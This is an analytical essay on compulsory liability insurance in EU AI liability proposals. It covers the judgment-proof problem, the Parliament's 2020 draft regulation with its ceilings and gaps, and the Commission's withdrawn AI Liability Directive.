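# Compulsory insurance in AI liability proposals and what happens if insurers withdraw

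## What a duty to insure does, and what it needs from the market

Compulsory liability insurance is insurance that the law requires a person or firm to hold before doing something that could harm others. Car insurance is the familiar example, and many countries also require cover for aircraft operators, shipowners and lawyers. An insurance mandate is the legal duty to hold such insurance. Many mandates also accept other forms of financial security, meaning any recognised proof of ability to pay, such as a bank guarantee, a bond or money set aside. The number of mandates varies widely between countries. Koch (2012), in *Compulsory Insurance*, counts more than 100 kinds of compulsory cover in France, Italy and Portugal, but only one in Ireland.

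Since 2020, lawmakers and scholars have proposed insurance mandates for artificial intelligence. The European Parliament wanted one for operators of high-risk AI systems. Later proposals would cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. A firm can comply with any of these mandates only while insurers sell the coverage, and in 2026 many insurers are excluding AI from their standard policies.

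### What a liability policy promises

Liability insurance covers what the policyholder legally owes other people for harm, but not the policyholder's own losses. The policyholder pays a premium, which has to cover the insurer's expected claims, its running costs and a return on the capital it holds for years when claims are unusually high.

Three terms in the contract determine how much protection the premium buys. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, per event or per year. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. Suppose a company has a limit of 5 million and a deductible of 100,000, and a court orders it to pay 6 million. The company pays the first 100,000, the insurer pays the next 5 million, and the company pays the last 900,000, if it has the money. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss, such as pollution or deliberate harm, from the policy.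 If the 6 million arose from an excluded cause, the insurer pays nothing.

Insurers buy insurance against their own worst losses, which is called reinsurance. Capacity is the total limit that insurers and reinsurers together are willing to sell for a given risk. An insurer that loses its reinsurance for a risk will usually sell less cover for it, so a reinsurer the policyholder has never dealt with may determine how much cover the policyholder can buy.

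Most liability policies run for one year. At renewal the insurer may change the price, cut the limit, add an exclusion or decline to continue. Parliament can set a required limit by statute and leave it in place for decades, even though the policies that satisfy it must be renegotiated every year.

### Two reasons to make it compulsory

Legislators require liability insurance mostly to protect victims. A judgment against a bankrupt company is worth little, which leaves the injured person or the public to pay the hospital bills. Koch treats protecting the injured party as the main aim of compulsory liability insurance and lists what a scheme needs to achieve it. The law must prescribe the risk, the minimum sum and the limits on exclusions. It must also stop the insurer from refusing to pay the victim because the policyholder broke the policy's terms. Finally, some authority must check that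 firms buy the cover and keep it.

Economists tend to justify compulsory insurance by its effect on incentives. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to victims, citing a US survey in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out. On that view, making firms pay for the risk they create is a better reason for a mandate than compensating victims.

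The two aims conflict when the rule is drafted. Requiring the insurer to always pay the victim protects the victim, but it also removes the insurer's strongest deterrent against a careless policyholder, the threat of refusing to pay. The insurer can try to recover the money from the policyholder afterwards, but this helps only if the policyholder is solvent. Faure (2006), in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*, gives this as one reason insurers are reluctant to see cover made compulsory.

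### A firm with 10 million that can do 100 million of harm

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it may owe. Even a firm with substantial assets is judgment-proof if the harm it may cause exceeds them. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

If a firm with 10 million in assets causes an accident that does 100 million of harm to strangers, and a court holds it liable for the full amount, the firm pays 10 million and goes bankrupt. Someone else bears the other 90 million. The owners lose the same amount whether an accident does 10 million of harm or 100 million, so they have no financial reason to consider the difference.

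Now suppose the chance of the accident is 2% a year, and a safety measure costing 300,000 a year would halve it. Expected harm, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from 2 million a year to 1 million, so the measure is worth buying. But the firm has only 10 million to lose, so the one-percentage-point cut in risk saves it only 100,000 a year, and it won't buy the measure.

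The same gap distorts the earlier decision about whether to run the activity at all. The firm counts 200,000 of expected liability against its profits when it should count 2 million. A line of business that earns 500,000 a year therefore looks attractive, although society would be better off without it.

The firm will not fix this by insuring voluntarily either. A fair premium for a limit of 100 million would be 2 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would cover harm the firm could not have paid for itself. Shavell gives the example of someone with 30,000 in assets who faces a liability of 100,000. Seven-tenths of the premium would bring that person no benefit, so even someone who dislikes risk may rationally stay uninsured. The law has to make insurance compulsory because the parties it most needs to reach have the least reason to buy it.

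What happens next depends on how the insurer sets the premium. The table assumes that the premium equals expected claims, with no overheads, and that the required limit is the full 100 million.

| Situation | Yearly cost without the safety measure | Yearly cost with it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm counted, as society would | 2,000,000 | 1,300,000 | Take the measure |
| Firm uninsured | 200,000 | 400,000 | Skip it |
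| Firm insured, premium follows the risk | 2,000,000 | 1,300,000 | Take the measure |
| Firm insured, flat premium | 2,000,000 | 2,300,000 | Skip it |

With a risk-based premium, the firm weighs the same costs and benefits as society. If it spends 300,000 on the safety measure, the insurer sees this and halves the premium, which saves the firm 1 million. With a flat premium, the firm gets no discount and has none of its own money at stake in an accident, so it would spend 300,000 and save nothing. Its incentive to take the measure is then weaker than it was without insurance, when it stood to save 100,000. This weakening of care through insurance is called moral hazard.

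Partial cover does not entirely solve this problem. Shavell identifies a second effect, in which paying the premium leaves the firm with less to lose and so less reason to reduce the risk. If the firm pays a flat 1.8 million for a limit of 90 million, it has 8.2 million left to lose in a disaster, and halving the risk is worth 82,000 to it, down from 100,000 before it paid the premium.

A flat premium still does some good, because the firm must pay 2 million a year to be in business and so closes the line that earned 500,000. But it gives the firms that stay open no reward for being careful. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* therefore argues that the case for a mandate depends on what insurers can observe. Compulsory full cover produces the right level of care if insurers can see how careful a firm is and price accordingly. Otherwise it may do harm,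 and even a ban on liability insurance could work better.

The law could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement works better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care firms take, but may work worse when they cannot. An asset requirement is crude, however, because a 100 million minimum would shut out the firm in the example even if it earned 5 million a year and could easily pay for the harm it was likely to cause.

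The argument for a mandate is strongest where the victims are strangers rather than customers, because customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, which already gives the seller a reason to be careful. The argument is also stronger under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, than under negligence, where it pays only if it fell short of proper care. Negligence narrows the judgment-proof gap because a careful firm escapes liability entirely. If the firm in the example has 20 million in assets, the safety measure saves it 200,000 under strict liability, and it declines. Under negligence the measure removes a 2% chance of losing everything, worth 400,000, and it accepts. With only 10 million it declines under both rules. Faure concludes that a legislature should introduce strict liability only together with some guarantee of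 solvency, and criticises the EU's 2004 environmental liability directive for introducing strict liability but leaving the guarantee to member states.

### Evidence from fuel tanks and oil wells

The difference between flat and risk-based prices has also been measured in practice, in insurance for underground fuel tanks. From the late 1980s, US federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, in most cases through private insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all set up funds that charged every owner the same small fee, typically about $100 per tank. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995 and sent owners to private insurers. One large insurer's base premiums ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one, with discounts for better leak detection and a surcharge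 of 10 to 20% after a leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) found that leaks in Michigan then fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states, and estimated that this amounted to over 3,000 avoided leaks in eight years.

That is good evidence that price matters, but it does not isolate the effect of basing the price on risk. Fuel taxes heavily subsidised the state funds, so owners in Michigan faced prices that were higher as well as more closely tied to risk. Some of the improvement came from owners closing bad tanks.

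Texas offers a cleaner test of the judgment-proof problem. In 2001 it began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms then had much better environmental results and produced less. Large drillers, whose own assets had always been at risk, barely changed, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019). The small drillers with the worst records left the market.

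The evidence on compulsory insurance is mixed. Faure cites research by Cohen and Dehejia that links compulsory car insurance in the United States to more traffic deaths, as the theory predicts when insurers control moral hazard poorly.

The largest AI developers can pay for ordinary harms out of their own funds, so they are judgment-proof mainly when harms are catastrophic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes this point about large firms generally. A small company that deploys someone else's model may exhaust its assets much sooner. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, lists insurers' tools against moral hazard, including deductibles, risk-based premiums, monitoring and refusal to insure. How well insurers use these tools is disputed, but when insurance is compulsory, a refusal can prevent a company from operating legally.

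### When a refusal becomes a ban

A firm that cannot find insurance may carry on uninsured if the law doesn't require cover, but under a duty to insure it has to stop unless the law accepts some other security that it can provide. The duty, combined with private insurers' refusal to sell cover, can therefore act as a ban even though no official has examined the activity and decided to prohibit it.

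Faure describes the insurer as the de facto licensor of any activity that requires insurance, and warns that a legislature that imposes a duty to insure depends on insurers' willingness to sell. He reports that this problem arose after Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990. After the US Oil Pollution Act of the same year, however, the market developed new instruments to meet the demand. Faure thinks the more competitive American insurance market probably explains the difference.

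The ban is sometimes desirable, as it was in Texas if the drillers who left were the worst polluters. But insurers may also refuse for reasons that have little to do with the applicant's conduct. They may lack the data to set a price, or they may fear accumulation, where one shared cause, such as a fault in a widely used AI model, produces losses under many policies at once. They then refuse careful and reckless firms alike, which removes the incentive for care that justified the mandate.

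One obvious response to insurers withdrawing is to require them to sell cover. Koch finds such obligations only in exceptional cases, chiefly motor insurance, and even there insurers may generally adjust their terms to the risk. Faure opposes these obligations because being free to refuse bad risks is one of the main ways insurers keep policyholders careful.

The fuel tank funds show how a state rescue can defeat the purpose of an insurance mandate. The states created these flat-fee funds because private cover in the 1980s was scarce, and expensive where it existed. The funds kept petrol stations open and gave victims someone to claim from, but they gave owners little reason to prevent leaks.

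### Price spike and withdrawal

Insurance can fail by becoming expensive or by becoming scarce, and a drafter should distinguish the two. A price spike is a sharp rise in premiums while cover is still on sale. A withdrawal occurs when insurers stop supplying the required cover, whether by declining applicants, cutting limits or adding exclusions.

Suppose the firm in the example has taken its safety measure and pays a fair premium of 1 million. In a price spike, the insurer raises the premium to 4 million. If the firm earns 6 million before insurance, it can pay the higher premium and victims remain protected. If it earns 3 million, it closes, even though its activity was worth more than the expected harm. The higher premiums rise, the more firms close, starting with those with the thinnest margins.

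If insurers withdraw, a firm earning 50 million can no more comply than one earning 3 million, because neither can buy a policy. Firms may be unable to comply even if some insurers stay. If the law requires a limit of 100 million and insurers offer at most 40 million, a firm with the largest available policy is still in breach. An exclusion is harder to spot, because the regulator can file a certificate showing the right limit when the policy does not cover the harm the legislature was worried about.

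Unaffordable and unavailable cover can be hard to tell apart, because an insurer that does not want the business can quote an absurd price. Legislation still needs to distinguish them. Time to adjust or a subsidy may carry firms through a price spike, but neither makes cover available when no insurer is selling it. Koch groups the two together as situations in which only a public scheme will work, which is too coarse for drafting.

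Anyone drafting or judging a mandate should therefore start with the duty itself: who must insure, against which harms, up to what limit, with which exclusions allowed, and what happens when a policy lapses. They should then check whether insurers sell cover that meets that exact wording, because insurers may sell some AI insurance but none that satisfies the clause. The third step is to trace how the supply could fail, including failures that begin with reinsurers. Testing the text is useful only after these steps, and it involves supposing first that premiums jump and then that the cover is gone, and working out who must stop and who goes unpaid. Redrafting comes last, and every change requires another supply check, since a higher limit or fewer permitted exclusions would alter what insurers will agree to sell.

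## Reading the duty in the European Parliament's 2020 resolution

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution with a complete draft regulation attached, including a duty for operators of high-risk AI systems to hold liability insurance. Parliament cannot start the legislative procedure itself, so the resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation. The draft never became law, but it is still useful to a drafter because it sets out the duty in articles that include sums of money.

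### From robot producers to AI operators

The idea goes back to February 2017, when Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robot producers. The same day, Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, objected that compulsory insurance works only where insurers have enough claims data, fairly standard risks and plenty of capacity (EUbusiness, 2017). He said robotics did not meet these conditions.

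In November 2019 an EU expert group on liability and new technologies recommended strict liability for developers of defective systems and for operators with a high degree of control over a system that could do significant harm. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, quote the group's view that compulsory insurance becomes more suitable as potential harm grows and operators become less able to pay for that harm themselves.

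Axel Voss, the member who prepared the resolution for Parliament's legal affairs committee, published a first draft in May 2020. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020) put the duty to insure only on the "deployer" of a high-risk system. Parliament then amended the text heavily and adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary. Several of the amendments changed what insurers would have had to supply.

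### Two operators, two policies

Suppose a cleaning contractor runs autonomous street sweepers, and a software company supplies their map data and keeps updating their driving software. The contractor is a frontend operator, which Article 3 defines as anyone who exercises some control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from it. The software company is a backend operator because it continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support.

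Article 4(1) makes operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. If a sweeper injures a pedestrian, its operators are liable even if they prove they took care, unless force majeure caused the injury. Article 11 makes the two operators jointly and severally liable, so the pedestrian can claim the whole sum from either. The operator that pays can then recover part of it from the other, in proportion to how much control each had over the risk.

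Article 4(4) adds the insurance mandate, so the draft pairs strict liability with a guarantee of solvency, as Faure had advised. The frontend operator must ensure that liability insurance covers the system's operations, and the backend operator must ensure that business or product liability insurance covers its services. Both policies must be "adequate" to the compensation set out in Articles 5 and 6. Under Article 12(2), an operator also bears any share that the other cannot pay, so the contractor's insurer is exposed to the software company's insolvency as well as to the contractor's own accidents.

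The proposed regulation does not make clear which software companies must insure. Its definition of "operator" excludes backend operators whose liability the EU's Product Liability Directive already covers. But Article 4(4) places the duty to insure on "the backend operator", a term that Article 3 defines without that exception. On a literal reading, a software company could escape strict liability under the regulation and still have to insure up to the regulation's ceilings. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, finds that the proposal does not conclusively settle what manufacturers are responsible for. *AI and Civil Liability*, a commentary published by the AI-Regulation Chair, questions whether a company that buys its data from a broker is a backend operator at all, because the definition requires a backend operator to define the features, provide the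 data and provide the support.

Insurance that an operator already has counts towards the duty. If a compulsory scheme such as motor insurance already covers the sweepers for the required amounts, the contractor need not buy a second policy. Parliament also counted "existing voluntary corporate insurance funds", a phrase that does not appear in Voss's draft and that Parliament did not define. The phrase might include a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures, but it would be hard to read it as covering a bank guarantee or a bond. Parliament did not name an authority to decide whether a fund qualifies.

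### Ten victims sharing EUR 2 million

The insurance amounts required under Article 4(4) come from Article 5, which caps an operator's liability at EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for property damage or for "significant immaterial harm" that causes a verifiable economic loss. Voss had proposed caps of EUR 10 million and EUR 2 million.

When one operation harms several people and their combined claims exceed the ceiling, Article 5(2) reduces each payment pro rata. Suppose a sweeper injures ten people, each with losses of EUR 600,000. Their claims total EUR 6 million, but the operator owes only the ceiling of EUR 2 million, so each person receives EUR 200,000.

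The resolution can also be read as giving each victim a separate ceiling. Article 5(1) caps compensation for harm to "an affected person", and recital 16 says the ceiling refers to the harm of a single person from a single operation. If the ceiling is EUR 2 million per victim, all ten victims receive their full EUR 600,000. The drafting history probably explains why Article 5(1) does not match Article 5(2). In Voss's draft, the first paragraph set a "maximum total amount" for "one or several persons", and the second contained the pro rata rule. Parliament rewrote the first paragraph around one person and left the second unchanged. The shared ceiling is the stronger reading because Article 5(2) expressly covers several victims and still refers to "maximum total amounts", but an insurer could not rely on that reading until a court had agreed.

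The table shows how much depends on the answer, again with losses of EUR 600,000 per person.

| Text and reading | Ten people injured | One hundred people injured |
|---|---|---|
| Voss's draft, EUR 10 million shared | EUR 600,000 each, EUR 6 million in total | EUR 100,000 each, EUR 10 million in total |
| Adopted text, EUR 2 million shared | EUR 200,000 each, EUR 2 million in total | EUR 20,000 each, EUR 2 million in total |
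| Adopted text, EUR 2 million per person | EUR 600,000 each, EUR 6 million in total | EUR 600,000 each, EUR 60 million in total |

Article 6 also contains a plain mistake. It lists the losses that can be compensated, such as medical costs and lost earnings, but for people who survive their injuries it refers to the property ceiling in Article 5(1)(b). Read literally, this halves the maximum for a survivor to EUR 1 million. Voss's draft contains the same wrong reference.

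A shared ceiling helps insurers because it limits what any one operation can cost them, but it can leave victims undercompensated and weaken operators' incentive to prevent harm. A contractor with EUR 500 million in assets would owe EUR 2 million for the EUR 6 million of harm in the example, so it would have the same weak incentive as a judgment-proof company. Victims could still bring claims under contract or product liability law, which Article 2(3) preserves. That article does not list ordinary negligence law, so it is unclear whether victims could sue the operator for the rest by proving fault.

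*AI and Civil Liability* also points out that a victim could recover more from the operator of a less dangerous system. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 9 leaves the amount of compensation to national law, which may be more generous in countries such as France or Belgium. The insurance requirement could have been kept manageable without capping liability. As Faure and Li note, a legislature can cap the sum that a firm must insure and leave its liability unlimited.

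### One fault in 10,000 operations

The ceiling applies to each operation, so the total cost of a fault that affects many operations can exceed it. Suppose the software company sends a defective update to 10,000 sweepers, and each then causes injuries that reach the EUR 2 million ceiling. If each sweeper's run counts as a separate operation, the total is EUR 20 billion.

Parliament did not define "operation". If the whole fleet counts as one system carrying out one operation, all the victims share EUR 2 million, or EUR 200 per accident. Recital 16 supports the higher figure, because it justifies the low ceiling by contrasting a single operation with the Product Liability Directive, which covers many products, or a whole product line, with the same defect.

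A single operation is harder to identify when software runs continuously. An autonomous traffic management system, also on Voss's list of high-risk systems, might set signals wrongly for a weekend and cause 50 serious collisions. The whole weekend could count as one operation, with a ceiling of EUR 2 million for injuries, or the faulty control of each junction could count as a separate operation, with a combined ceiling of up to EUR 100 million.

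A policy that pays up to EUR 2 million per event and EUR 10 million per year would run out after five operations that reach the injury ceiling. Parliament gave no yearly figure by which operators could judge whether such a policy is "adequate" before buying it.

The two operators also face unequal uncertainty. A contractor with ten sweepers faces at most EUR 20 million from the defective update, if each sweeper has one accident. The software company serves 1,000 such contractors and could face the full EUR 20 billion if the regulation's joint liability applies to it. The duty to insure the backend operator concentrates this accumulation of potential losses in one company's policy.

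### Thirty years to bring a claim

Article 7 gives people 30 years from the date of the harm to claim for death or injury. For property damage and immaterial harm, the period is 10 years from the loss or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ends first. According to the law firm CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI*, these periods are much longer than those in the Product Liability Directive.

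A long period protects people whose injuries take years to appear, but it is hard to cover with policies that run for one year. Suppose a sweeper injures a child in 2030 and she claims in 2055. Some liability policies cover harm that happens during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives. The 2030 insurer would then have to set money aside for 25 years for a claim it might never receive, and pay when she claimed. Other policies cover only claims made during the policy year, so she would depend on the contractor still being in business and buying insurance in 2055.

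Parliament did not specify which type of policy an operator must hold, nor did it require cover to continue after an operator closes. An operator could apparently comply every year by holding the second type, then close and leave the child with nobody to claim from.

### A blank Annex and a retroactive list

The duty applies to high-risk systems, and Article 4(2) requires an Annex listing all of them. Voss had filled it with five entries: drones, vehicles at the two highest levels of automation, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning devices for public places. Parliament emptied the Annex, so nobody could tell from the adopted text who would need insurance.

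The Commission was to fill in the list and review it at least every six months. Each change would take effect six months after adoption, so an operator whose system was added would have only those six months to find cover. Parliament also wanted the Commission to begin its risk assessment alongside the product safety assessment. Otherwise a dangerous system could reach the market before anyone had classified it and operate without compulsory insurance.

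Article 3(c) bases the high-risk classification on how severe and likely the harm is, how autonomously the system makes decisions, and how people use it. The operator's ability to pay is not a factor. Faure and Li object that high risk differs from insolvency risk, and that only the latter justifies an insurance mandate. They give the example of recruitment software, which the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classed as high-risk. Such software can harm people's dignity without threatening to bankrupt the company that uses it.

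Under paragraph 21 of the resolution, the operator of a system that the Commission has not yet assessed or listed as high-risk should be strictly liable if the system causes repeated incidents with serious harm. If the Commission then lists the system, the listing should apply retroactively from the first proven incident that caused serious harm.

Suppose a delivery robot seriously injures someone in March 2027 and someone else in September, and the Commission lists it as high-risk in June 2028. Strict liability would then apply from March 2027. The operator may have had no insurance then, because no law required it, and cannot buy a policy in 2028 for accidents that have already happened. If the operator did have a policy, the insurer had priced it for fault-based liability. An insurer that anticipates this will charge more for unlisted systems or exclude liability that results from later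 classification.

*AI and Civil Liability* notes that Parliament did not carry paragraph 21 into the draft articles. It also raises the questions of who would decide that incidents were "repeated" and whether two would be enough. A drafter who adopted the rule would need to answer those questions and say whether retroactive listing puts an operator in breach of the duty to insure for the earlier period. A fairer version would apply strict liability retroactively but start the insurance duty only after notice, though some early victims would still have no insurer to pay their claims.

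### What Parliament expected from insurers

In his explanatory statement, Voss predicted that insurers would "come up with an adequate solution" if operators needed new cover, and he rejected publicly funded compensation as an unnecessary burden on taxpayers. His one exception was that member states could set up temporary funds after a mass event comparable to a large terrorist attack.

By October Parliament was less sure, conceding in paragraph 25 that missing data and uncertainty about the future make it hard for insurers to develop suitable products. It also warned that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably produce one-size-fits-all policies with disproportionately high premiums, and that operators would choose the cheapest policy over the best cover. In paragraph 24 Parliament says that uncertainty about the risks should not make premiums "prohibitively high".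 It also says the technology is still very rare and the discussion is mostly about the future.

In response, Parliament asked the Commission to work with the insurance industry on data and new kinds of policy. It kept Voss's view that a publicly funded mechanism at EU level is "not the right way" to fill gaps in insurance. The draft contains no cap on premiums, no subsidy and no power to delay the duty if prices rise, so nothing in it would enforce the statement about prohibitive premiums.

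Recital 22 encourages member states to set up temporary special compensation funds for two situations. One is an event with many victims, where compensation far exceeds the ceilings. The other is harm from a system that the Commission has not yet listed and that is therefore not yet insured. If a listed system injures one pedestrian and its operator has no policy because every insurer refused, neither situation applies. Parliament had considered high prices and very large losses, but made no provision for insurers withdrawing.

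The same recital proposes investigating whether insurance could attach to the product instead of the responsible person. Article 4(4) partly allows this, since the frontend operator must ensure that insurance covers the system's operations but does not have to be the policyholder. A manufacturer could perhaps sell sweepers with cover included, but the backend operator would still have to arrange its own policy.

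### What the draft articles leave out

The 2020 draft addresses only two of Koch's requirements for a compulsory scheme, the risk and the minimum sum. It defines the risk by reference to a blank list, and the minimum sum depends on a disputed ceiling. The draft sets no limits on exclusions and names no authority to check that operators are insured.

The articles give an operator that cannot find cover no waiver, no grace period and no general right to offer another form of financial security, so it must stop operating or break the law. They also do not require insurers to sell cover.

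The draft does not give the victim a direct claim against the insurer either, although Article 12(4) lets an insurer that has compensated a victim take over the victim's claims against others. EU motor insurance law does give victims a direct claim. Without one, the injured pedestrian has to pursue the contractor, and if the contractor is bankrupt, national law determines whether the insurance money goes to the pedestrian or to other creditors. The draft also does not prevent the insurer from refusing to pay because the contractor missed a premium or concealed a fault.

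Parliament set no penalty for operating without insurance and required no certificate or register, so compliance would depend on the enforcement each member state chose to add.

The reports required by the review clause would not have revealed a failing insurance market. Article 14 asks the Commission to report every three years on matters such as accidents, court cases and compensation paid by insurers. It does not mention premiums, refusals, exclusions or the coverage limits insurers offer. Payouts could fall because systems had become safer or because insurers had stopped covering them, and these statistics would not distinguish the two.

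### Objections from insurers and scholars

Two days after the vote, Madongo (2020), in *EU Insurers Push Back On 'Premature' Mandatory AI Plans*, reported that insurers opposed the mandate and that their European trade association considered the available data insufficient for the plans to work. Insurance Europe's *New paper outlines European insurance industry positions on liability and artificial intelligence* (2021) warned that major changes, including mandatory insurance or a separate AI liability regime, could make risks difficult to insure, and asked for legislation to wait until the risks were better understood. The federation has an obvious interest in keeping its members free to choose their business. Its response to the Commission's later proposal for an AI liability directive, *Key messages on the EC proposal on AILD*, treats contractual freedom as a condition for insurers to support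 innovation in AI. Parliament had accepted the point about missing data in its own resolution, so the disagreement was over whether to impose the duty before the data existed.

Faure and Li largely favour waiting. They would introduce a duty only where enough cover is available and evidence shows that an activity could cause serious damage and leave the responsible party insolvent. Otherwise, they argue, society loses the benefits of systems that nobody will insure. This test is sensible for an existing market but too strict to apply to every new one. Some cover appears only once the law creates demand for it, as Faure's own account of the US Oil Pollution Act shows.

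Their most useful criticism is that Parliament relies almost exclusively on insurance. International conventions that require financial security accept alternatives to insurance. So does the EU directive on storing carbon dioxide underground, for which Commission guidance mentions escrow accounts, bank guarantees and letters of credit. These alternatives can work better than insurance for new and specialised risks. BP had no insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, yet it paid enormous damages from its own resources. Shipowners pool their liabilities in mutual associations, whose members have reason to watch one another's conduct and often understand the risk better than an outside insurer does.

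Allowing a wider range of security would have made the 2020 duty less dependent on insurers, but more so for well-funded operators. A large software company could set money aside or fund a captive insurer. A contractor with ten sweepers and little capital would struggle to obtain a bank guarantee for several million euros, and is also more likely to be judgment-proof. A mutual pool is more promising for such firms, provided that enough of them run similar systems.

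Faure and Li also object to placing the duty on several parties, because each pays for cover against the same harm. They prefer the motor insurance model, in which one policy attaches to the vehicle, the victim claims directly from the insurer, and the insurer then pursues the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, likewise recommends holding a single operator strictly liable for harm caused by a high-risk system. In the sweeper example, the contractor would buy the only compulsory policy, and its insurer would seek reimbursement from the software company if a defective update caused the harm.

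That arrangement would spare the pedestrian from working out who was at fault. It would also spread the compulsory cover for the 10,000 sweepers across the contractors' policies. However, the insurers could still claim reimbursement from the software company, which would have no compulsory policy to cover those claims. If the company could not pay, the contractors' insurers would bear the loss, so they would need to know which of their customers used the same software.

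## Reading the AI Liability Directive, which postponed the question

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission responded to Parliament's 2020 resolution by proposing the *AI Liability Directive*, which contained no duty to insure. The directive would have helped victims prove fault-based claims under national law. It left strict liability for operators and compulsory insurance to a later review. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, so that review will not take place.

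### Easier proof for victims

National law usually requires a victim to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), published with the proposal, illustrates why AI makes this hard. In one scenario, a cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. The vision software may have been flawed, the operator may have failed to install an update, the employee monitoring the fleet may have been careless, or an attacker may have tampered with the robot. Even an expert with access to the robot's logs might be unable to tell which of these caused the collision.

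The Commission proposed two remedies. Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, once the claimant had shown the claim was plausible. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

Under Article 4, the court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant had to establish that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, and to prove that the output had caused the harm. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could rebut the presumption in either case.

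If the baby's parents prove that the operator failed to supervise the robot as its instructions required, they would not have to explain how that lapse led the software to fail to detect the stroller. The operator could still escape liability by showing that proper supervision would not have prevented the accident.

Insurers would therefore have had to price a higher chance that claims succeed, but not liability without fault. They would have remained free to set limits, add exclusions and decline applicants, because the proposal prescribed no insurance policy. But a change in liability law can reduce the supply of insurance even when nobody has to buy it. Insurance Europe argued in its paper on the proposal that the vague threshold for disclosure would encourage litigation, deter insurers from providing cover and raise premiums.

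### Three options and their estimated premiums

The European Commission compared three options. The first only made it easier for claimants to prove their case. The second also imposed strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, with or without compulsory insurance. The third started with the first option's measures and added a later review of whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed. For each option, the table shows the estimated increase in liability premiums across the EU and the total score.

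| Option | Extra premiums per year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Easier proof | EUR 5.35 million to 16.1 million | 24 |
| 2. Easier proof and strict liability, no new duty to insure | EUR 8.89 million to 26.82 million | 21 for both versions of option 2 |
| 2. The same, with compulsory insurance | EUR 12.44 million to 37.57 million | 21 for both versions of option 2 |
| 3. Easier proof, then a review | Same as option 1 | 24 |

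These estimates assume that premiums attributable to AI would rise by 15%, 25% or 35%. Compulsory insurance accounts for the difference between 25% and 35%, partly because it would leave insurers less free to manage risk through exclusions and coverage limits.

The arithmetic is doubtful. The assessment puts existing AI-related premiums at EUR 10.57 million to EUR 32.21 million, and 15% of that is about EUR 1.6 million to EUR 4.8 million, less than a third of the increase it reports. Either increase is tiny compared with the EUR 42 billion a year paid for general liability insurance. But an EU-wide total is a poor guide to what a contractor with ten street sweepers would pay, and the calculation assumes that insurers would sell the cover.

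The second option was in some ways better designed than Parliament's draft. It would have applied only to professional operators and let victims claim directly from the insurer, which could then recover the money from a manufacturer or anyone else at fault. Existing compulsory insurance, such as that for motor vehicles and drones above 20 kg, would have continued to apply without a second insurance requirement.

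The second option lost one point each for legal certainty, coherence and proportionality. On efficiency, the criterion that included insurance costs, it scored the same as the others. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had insisted that the first and third options score equally because their immediate effects were the same. The Commission then chose the third largely on political grounds. This choice let it acknowledge Parliament's request for strict liability without imposing strict liability on businesses, most of which opposed it.

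### Why the Commission waited

The main difficulty was scope, because most of the systems that might justify strict liability were not yet on the market and the European Commission doubted that it could define them precisely enough. Precision matters more for an insurance mandate than for many other rules because a firm must have the policy before it starts operating. The Commission also thought that easing the burden of proof might be enough to get victims compensated.

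Insurers' lack of claims data was another reason to wait. At a workshop in February 2022, the member states that commented on insurance said that compulsory cover should be considered if strict liability was introduced, but that its availability from insurers should be checked first. Parliament's draft omitted this check.

The Commission expected the data shortage to be temporary. It predicted that AI systems would generate data quickly and that a competitive insurance market with moderate prices would follow. It cited a Munich Re product that lets AI providers guarantee their systems' performance. It also relied on industry statements, including Insurance Europe's view that general liability policies usually covered material damage caused by AI because insurers sold them on an all-risks basis.

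That last point was weak evidence of a stable market. A policy may cover AI simply because the insurer has not excluded it. Insurers can add an exclusion at the next renewal, and many are now doing so.

### What Article 5 required

Article 5(1) of the European Commission's proposal set the review for five years after the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. That deadline was two years after the directive's entry into force. The Commission would report to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee, and attach a legislative proposal "where appropriate".

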